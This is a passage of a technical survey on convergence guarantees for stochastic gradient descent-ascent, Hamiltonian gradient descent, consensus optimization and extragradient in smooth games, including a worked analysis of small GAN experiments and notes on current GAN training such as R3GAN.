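E‖x_k − x*‖² ≤ (1 − γμ_H − ημ)^k ‖x_0 − x*‖² + 4(η²σ² + γ²σ_H²)/(γμ_H + ημ),

where σ_H² is the noise in the estimate of ∇H at x*. The proof adds the one-step inequalities for the two methods. It halves the permitted step sizes because it bounds the squared length of the combined step by twice the sum of the two squared lengths.

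Loizou and colleagues conclude that both parts should be present for faster convergence. That holds for fixed η and γ, but the largest steps permitted for SCO are half those for SGDA and SHGD, which cancels the gain. At these largest steps, the bound on the squared distance shrinks by a fraction μ/(4ℓ) + μ_H/(4ℒ) per step, the average of the fractions for SGDA, μ/(2ℓ), and SHGD, μ_H/(2ℒ). SCO's guaranteed rate is therefore between half and all of the better method's rate, which is useful when it is unclear whether rotation or curvature dominates. The table gives the number of full-batch steps that guarantee a 10,000-fold reduction in squared distance.

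| Game | SGDA | Hamiltonian descent | Consensus optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x1² + 10·x1·x2 − ½x2² | 1,860 | 14 | 32 |
| ½x1² − 50x2² | 1,840 | 184,000 | 3,640 |

For the deterministic method, Abernethy and colleagues had proved a factor of 1 − μ_H/(4L_H) per step, where L_H is the smoothness constant of H. They treated the gradient part as a perturbation that might work against the Hamiltonian part, and expected that a better analysis was possible. The new factor, 1 − μ_H/(4L_H) − μ/(4ℓ), includes a term for the gradient part's own progress. This raises the guaranteed rate by about one per cent in the first game of the table and makes it about a hundred times higher in the second.

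SCO also converges to x* at a rate of 1/k with decreasing steps. This second theorem sets η = γ, with the common step at most 1/(4·max{ℓ, ℒ}). Using a common step makes the guarantee depend on the units of the cost functions, because multiplying every cost function by 10 multiplies ℓ by 10 but ℒ by 100.

### Why EC excludes bilinear games

The length of an average is at most the average length, so EC implies

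‖ξ(x)‖² ≤ E‖ξ_v(x) − ξ_v(x*)‖² ≤ ℓ⟨ξ(x), x − x*⟩.

The inner product must therefore be positive wherever ξ is nonzero. In a bilinear game it is zero everywhere, so no ℓ satisfies EC. Adding a small curvature μ to x1·x2 makes EC hold with ℓ = μ + 1/μ, which grows without limit as μ goes to zero.

Loizou and colleagues also state their SCO theorems for μ = 0, where the only requirement on the pull is ⟨ξ(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0. Bilinear games meet that requirement, but the theorems still assume EC whenever η is positive. The extra case in fact adds no games. Quasi-strong convexity of H with a unique solution implies ‖ξ(x)‖² ≥ μ_H‖x − x*‖², and combining this with the inequality above gives

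⟨ξ(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ (μ_H/ℓ)‖x − x*‖².

Any such game is already quasi-strongly monotone. For purely bilinear games, the analysis covers only the Hamiltonian part, with η = 0, which is the SHGD theorem from the previous year.

### Experiments on quadratic games

Loizou and colleagues tested SGDA, SHGD and SCO on strongly monotone quadratic games with 100 samples and 100 parameters per player. They used one sample per update, took the step sizes from the theorems and averaged the results over five runs. As ℓ/μ increased across three games, SGDA slowed down markedly, while SHGD and SCO were less affected. SHGD converged faster than SGDA but to a larger neighbourhood of the solution. SCO was nearly as fast as SHGD and ended nearly as close to the solution as SGDA. Both SGDA and SCO reached higher precision when their step sizes began decreasing at the predicted time.

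The plots show progress per iteration, which favours the methods with a Hamiltonian part because each of their steps takes several times as much computation as an SGDA step. The experiments also don't include the non-monotone games that the theorems cover.

The step sizes differ somewhat from those in the theorems because the code computes each sample's co-coercivity constant from the eigenvalues of its Jacobian. That formula is exact only if the Jacobian commutes with its transpose, which the Jacobians in these tests generally do not. For ½x1² + 2·x1·x2 − (3/2)x2², the formula gives 3.5 and the definition gives 7. The step sizes still left some margin in practice, since SGDA diverged at four times its chosen step size and SHGD at three times.

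### Later analyses

Extragradient does not fit EC directly, because the gradient at the look-ahead point is a biased estimate of ξ at the current point. In *Stochastic Extragradient*, Gorbunov, Berard and colleagues (2021) generalised the condition to biased steps, and their version no longer implies that ξ is co-coercive. For the same-sample method, they also dropped the usual requirement that every ξ_i be monotone. Each sample has its own pull constant μ_i, which may be negative, and the theorem requires the average of these constants to be positive after the negative ones are multiplied by four. The number of steps then grows with L/μ instead of (L/μ)², where L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the samples and μ is that weighted average.

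In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2022), Beznosikov, Gorbunov and colleagues analyzed SGDA without assuming a unique solution or an unconstrained space. Their noise condition includes EC as a special case. It also covers distributed versions of SGDA that compress the gradients, and variance-reduced SGDA, which converges linearly to the solution itself. With decreasing step sizes, they improved the part of the SGDA bound that depends on the starting point from order 1/k² to exponential decay, but their schedule requires fixing the total number of iterations in advance. Their results also cover monotone games with μ = 0, but only for averaged iterates and still assuming a form of co-coercivity.

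Single-call methods reuse an earlier gradient for the look-ahead, so each step needs only one new gradient. Choudhury, Gorbunov and Loizou (2023), in *Single-Call Stochastic Extragradient Methods for Structured Non-monotone Variational Inequalities*, replaced EC for these methods with the expected residual condition,

E‖(ξ_v(x) − ξ_v(x*)) − (ξ(x) − ξ(x*))‖² ≤ (δ/2)‖x − x*‖².

The right-hand side contains a distance instead of the inner product ⟨ξ(x), x − x*⟩, so the condition holds for any Lipschitz samples, including those of bilinear games. Their theorems cover quasi-strongly monotone games and also games that satisfy ⟨ξ(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖ξ(x)‖² with ρ below 1/(2L), where L is now the Lipschitz constant of ξ. In these games the gradient step may point slightly away from the solution. For this wider class, a rate of 1/K over K steps requires batch sizes proportional to K, which is a severe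 restriction for large models.

The 2021 paper left open whether SGDA converges under co-coercivity alone, without quasi-strong monotonicity or a unique equilibrium. Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, proved that it does. In one of their examples, ξ = (x1 + x2, x1 + x2), so every point on the line x1 + x2 = 0 is an equilibrium. They allow the variance to grow with ‖x‖² and show that the expected squared length of the game gradient at the last iterate falls as log(t)/t^(1/3). This is much slower than the 1/k rate under quasi-strong monotonicity, although that rate is for the distance to a solution. *Optimal Last-Iterate Bounds for Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximation* (2026) also gives last-iterate bounds for this class and covers games where each player updates only with some fixed probability at each step.

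*From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) still assumes quasi-strong monotonicity and co-coercivity around the solution, but considers heavy-tailed noise and compressed gradients.

For games that are only monotone, the choice of samples again affects whether extragradient converges. In *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, Yoon and Loizou (2026) proved high-probability guarantees for averaged iterates on unbounded spaces without assuming bounded variance. Using different step sizes for the look-ahead and the update is known to make the last iterate of the independent-sample method converge. Yoon and Loizou constructed a monotone game in which the same-sample method diverges with probability one even with those step sizes.

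## What the guarantees say about training GANs

Consensus optimization began as a remedy for unstable GAN training, four years before Loizou and colleagues proved guarantees for its stochastic form. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, traced the instability to the eigenvalues of the Jacobian J at the solution. In an eigenvalue a + ib, the real part a measures the pull towards the solution and the imaginary part b measures rotation. Simultaneous gradient steps converge near the solution if every a is positive and

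η < 2a/(a² + b²)

for every eigenvalue. The game x1·x2 with added curvature μ is the special case a = μ and b = 1.

Mescheder and colleagues first considered descending on the Hamiltonian H alone. They found that this did not work well in practice and warned that it could end at an unstable stationary point or at a local minimum of H where the game gradient is not zero. They therefore added the Hamiltonian step to the ordinary gradient step. Near a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game with invertible J, the combined method converges for small enough steps, and giving the Hamiltonian step more weight lowers the ratio of b to a.

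Their first experiment used data from eight narrow normal distributions arranged in a circle. Over 20,000 steps, simultaneous gradient training jumped from one cluster to another, while consensus optimization converged smoothly to the whole distribution. Near the solution, most eigenvalues of J had real parts close to zero, and the added step moved them away from zero. They then trained convolutional GANs on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) and CelebA (celebrity faces) without batch normalization, a layer that usually stabilizes such networks. The two players' losses stayed almost constant during training. On CIFAR-10, consensus optimization ended with slightly better image quality than alternating gradient steps with batch normalization, and the gap widened when the networks had four convolutional layers instead of three.

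Mescheder and colleagues also reported that consensus optimization became less stable in deeper networks, where gradients in different layers can have very different sizes. They warned that giving the Hamiltonian part too much weight could make unstable stationary points stable and so lead to poor solutions. A year later, they repeated the warning in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018), writing that the method can introduce new, spurious points of attraction.

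### The GaussianGAN experiment

*Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* includes one GAN experiment, which its theorems do not cover. The data come from a standard normal distribution. The generator turns noise z into m + s·z, and the discriminator is the quadratic D(x) = φ0 + φ1·x + φ2·x². Loizou and colleagues used 10,000 samples, batches of 100, a step size of 0.02 and 10 random seeds, and drew all starting parameters uniformly between −1 and 1. They tried the Wasserstein loss, the original saturating GAN loss and the non-saturating variant that practitioners prefer.

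With the Wasserstein loss, SGDA failed to converge, and only L-SVRHG reduced H linearly. With the saturating loss, SGDA did best. The other methods, which all use the Hamiltonian, failed in 3 of the 10 runs, where H barely fell. The non-saturating loss gave very similar results. Loizou and colleagues also replaced the older biased estimator in consensus optimization with their unbiased one and found no significant difference. That is plausible with batches of 100, since the bias shrinks as the batch grows.

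The behaviour of SGDA follows from the shape of each game near its solution. For standard normal data, the Wasserstein objective is

g = φ2 − φ1·m − φ2(m² + s²).

Near m = 0, s = 1, φ1 = φ2 = 0, this game behaves like two separate copies of x1·x2, one coupling m with φ1 and the other coupling s with φ2 at twice the strength. Neither copy pulls SGDA toward this point, so it spirals outward, whereas H has a bowl-shaped minimum there. The saturating loss curves downward in the discriminator's weights, which supplies the missing pull.

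Loizou and colleagues attribute the failures of the Hamiltonian methods to the methods' assumption that every stationary point of the game is a solution. They argue that the Wasserstein game has a single stationary point, while the logarithms in the other losses break the assumption. But a direct calculation shows that all three games satisfy it. Let h = φ1 + 2φ2(m + s·z) be the slope of the discriminator at a generated point. Up to sign, the generator's two gradients are averages of h and z·h with positive weights. If both are zero, the weighted average of h² is also zero, because h is a constant plus a multiple of z. Hence h = 0 for every z, so either the discriminator is constant or s = 0. If s = 0, the generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator's gradient cannot be zero because the real data are spread out. If the discriminator is constant, its gradient is zero only when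 m = 0 and s = ±1, and these points are solutions.

The trouble lies in H, which can have stationary points that the game lacks. For the Wasserstein game,

H = ½[(φ1 + 2φ2·m)² + 4φ2²·s² + m² + (1 − m² − s²)²].

The Hamiltonian H is zero only at m = 0, s = ±1, φ1 = φ2 = 0. Its gradient also vanishes at the origin, but that is a saddle point where H = ½ and the discriminator can still improve by changing φ2.

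Noise can push a method off a saddle point, but H also has local minima. When |φ2| ≥ ½, the last three terms in the bracket sum to at least (m² + s²) + (1 − m² − s²)², which is at least 3/4, so H is at least 3/8. H equals 3/8 when s = 0, m = ±1/√2 and φ1 = −2φ2·m, and these points are local minima if |φ2| > ½. At these minima, the generator has collapsed to a single value, about 0.71 or −0.71, and the game gradient is not zero. Some of them lie within the range of the starting parameters, for example at φ2 = 0.6, φ1 = −0.85, m = 0.71.

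L-SVRHG evidently avoided such points in the Wasserstein runs. Similar minima could explain the failed runs with the saturating loss, where H hardly changed. The theorems rule out such minima by requiring H to be quasi-strongly convex or satisfy the PL condition, but this four-parameter GAN meets neither condition.

The NeurIPS paper by Loizou and colleagues cites the earlier success of consensus optimization on GANs but contains no GAN experiment of its own.

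### Equilibria in larger GANs

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues examined whether trained GANs show the rotation that occurs in simple games. They trained GANs on a mixture of two normal distributions, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with the non-saturating loss and with a Wasserstein loss plus gradient penalty. They followed the straight line from the initial to the trained parameters and measured the cosine of the angle between that line and the game gradient. Under pure attraction, the cosine switches sign at the solution, and rotation adds a bump near it. Every combination of loss and dataset showed the bump, and the Jacobian had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts.

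The end points were usually stable, but they were not local Nash equilibria. The generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, so changing its parameters could have lowered that loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point as well. The generators still produced good images. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which would roll off if the saddle stopped but stays in the centre if the saddle rotates fast enough.

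Such points violate the 2020 paper's assumption that every stationary point is a solution. They also violate quasi-strong monotonicity, even locally. If only the generator's parameters shift, by a small vector v, that condition becomes vᵀ(∇²f)v ≥ μ‖v‖², where f is the generator's loss. The loss would have to curve upward in every direction, but Berard and colleagues found directions in which it curves downward. The SGDA theorem therefore does not apply to these end points. Hamiltonian descent converges near any stationary point where J is invertible, whether or not the point is stable, and does not require that curvature.

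Some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. If the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, an equilibrium exists, in which the discriminator is constant. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, showed that an equilibrium may not exist when the generator is too limited. In their example, the data are normal with standard deviation above 1, but a constraint keeps the standard deviation of the generator's output at 1 or below. In one dimension with the Wasserstein loss, the best discriminator against a centred generator is D(x) = |x|. Against that discriminator, the generator gains by shifting its mean away from zero, and the discriminator then has a new best response. Under the same loss, an equilibrium does exist if the constraint instead keeps the generator's output more spread out than the data.

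They also ran a test on image GANs. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator's objective could not have improved. The objective improved rapidly in all six combinations of three GAN types and two datasets, and the images lost their quality completely. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) considers generators that can match the data distribution but have only finitely many samples. It also raises the possibility that training reaches good results away from any Nash equilibrium.

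These findings limit what the convergence theorems can guarantee, but simple games are still useful. A large GAN may fail to train because of its architecture, the optimiser, too little data or rotation, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the run alone. The game x1·x2 has only rotation, and a few lines of algebra prove that descent-ascent diverges on it. Berard and colleagues defend low-dimensional examples because the rotation they measured in trained GANs is the kind those examples predict. A method that diverges on x1·x2 has no general convergence guarantee, but one that converges there may still fail on a GAN with four parameters.

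### Games that are monotone in their outputs

One way to extend the guarantees to neural networks is to make assumptions about the networks' outputs instead of their parameters. Squared error, for example, is convex in a network's predictions but not in its weights. A game has hidden monotone structure if the game gradient, taken with respect to the players' outputs, is monotone. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues, including Mitliagkas and Gidel, use this structure in an algorithm for deep networks in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* (2024).

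Let y(θ) be the outputs that parameters θ produce, and F(y) the game gradient with respect to those outputs. Each round computes the target y(θ_t) − ηF(y(θ_t)), the point that a gradient step would reach if the outputs could move freely. An ordinary optimiser such as Adam then adjusts the weights to reduce the surrogate loss

½‖y(θ) − [y(θ_t) − ηF(y(θ_t))]‖².

This inner problem has a single function to minimise, so standard deep learning tools apply. The optimiser only has to shrink the gap between the surrogate loss and its minimum to α² times its initial size.

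If the attainable outputs form a convex set and F is L-Lipschitz and strongly monotone with constant μ, the outputs converge linearly for α < μ/L and a small enough η. When minimising a single function, any α below 1 is enough. D'Orazio and colleagues use the example ½x1² + x1·x2 − ½x2² to show that games require a stricter bound. Updates that follow only the x1·x2 part meet the condition with α = 1/√2, but they diverge for every step size. Since μ/L is also 1/√2, the threshold cannot be any higher for this game.

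Their stochastic theorem builds directly on the 2021 paper. It uses the noise bound that expected co-coercivity implies, and it generalises the SGDA theorem to steps that only approximately follow the sampled gradient. It requires networks that can produce any output, and α must shrink with the square root of the step size.

D'Orazio and colleagues tested the method on two small games, versions of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors in which small nonlinear functions produce the players' strategies. They also tested it on value prediction in reinforcement learning, where it needed less data and ran faster than the standard method, TD(0). They did not train a GAN. The original GAN objective has some hidden structure, since it is linear in the distribution of generated data and concave in the discriminator's output. But linearity does not give strong monotonicity, so the theorem would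 have to be extended to cover that game.

### Current practice

Recent GAN training handles rotation mainly through the discriminator's loss. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simplified baseline called R3GAN. Its loss scores each generated image relative to a real one, which discourages the generator from ignoring parts of the data. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a co-author of the 2020 Hamiltonian paper, had introduced this relativistic loss. R3GAN adds two penalties proportional to the average of ‖∇_x D(x)‖², R1 over real images and R2 over generated ones.

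These penalties use the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the image x, which measures how steeply the score changes when the pixels change. The Hamiltonian contains the gradients of both players' losses with respect to their own parameters. In the simplest case, the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs the number x1, and the discriminator is linear with slope −x2, so the Wasserstein game is x1·x2. With an input-gradient penalty of weight γ, the discriminator maximises x1·x2 − (γ/2)x2². The penalty directly pulls only x2 toward zero, and the rotation in the game's dynamics then brings x1 toward zero as well. A Hamiltonian step pulls both parameters toward zero directly.

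Gradient descent-ascent converges on the penalised game for small steps, for example when γ < 2 and η < γ. The 2021 SGDA theorem doesn't cover this game, which is the simplest model of the penalty that practitioners use. The inner product ⟨ξ(x), x⟩ equals γx2², which is zero whenever x2 = 0, even far from the solution, so quasi-strong monotonicity and expected co-coercivity both fail.

Huang and colleagues use the same kind of eigenvalue analysis as Mescheder and colleagues to prove that their loss converges near the equilibrium with either penalty. Their experiments show that this local guarantee does not ensure stability at the start of training. On StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 classes of image, training with R1 alone diverged early. With both penalties it was stable, and the generator covered all 1,000 classes, compared with 693 for the classic GAN loss with the same penalties.

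The resulting model is competitive with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN reached a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of image quality on which lower is better) of 2.09 with one network evaluation per image. The diffusion model EDM scored 2.23 with 79 evaluations. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on large-scale text-to-image generation. Later in 2025, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* used R3GAN to generate images of embryos.

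Adversarial losses can also make diffusion models faster. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Huang and colleagues, the diffusion model DDPM needs 1,000 evaluations per image, while DDGAN, a hybrid that trains its denoising steps against a discriminator, needs 4. DDGAN's image quality is somewhat worse, with an FID of 3.75 against DDPM's 3.21 (lower is better).

R3GAN is trained without Hamiltonian or consensus steps. Research on these methods has continued, for example in *Adaptive Consensus Optimization Method for GANs* (2023). Other work by Mitliagkas is more visibly linked to R3GAN. Huang and colleagues cite his paper with Jolicoeur-Martineau on gradient penalties to explain the benefit of using R1 and R2 together. They also cite his work with Gidel and others on negative momentum, which can improve GAN training but adds a setting that is hard to tune. They chose to train without momentum.
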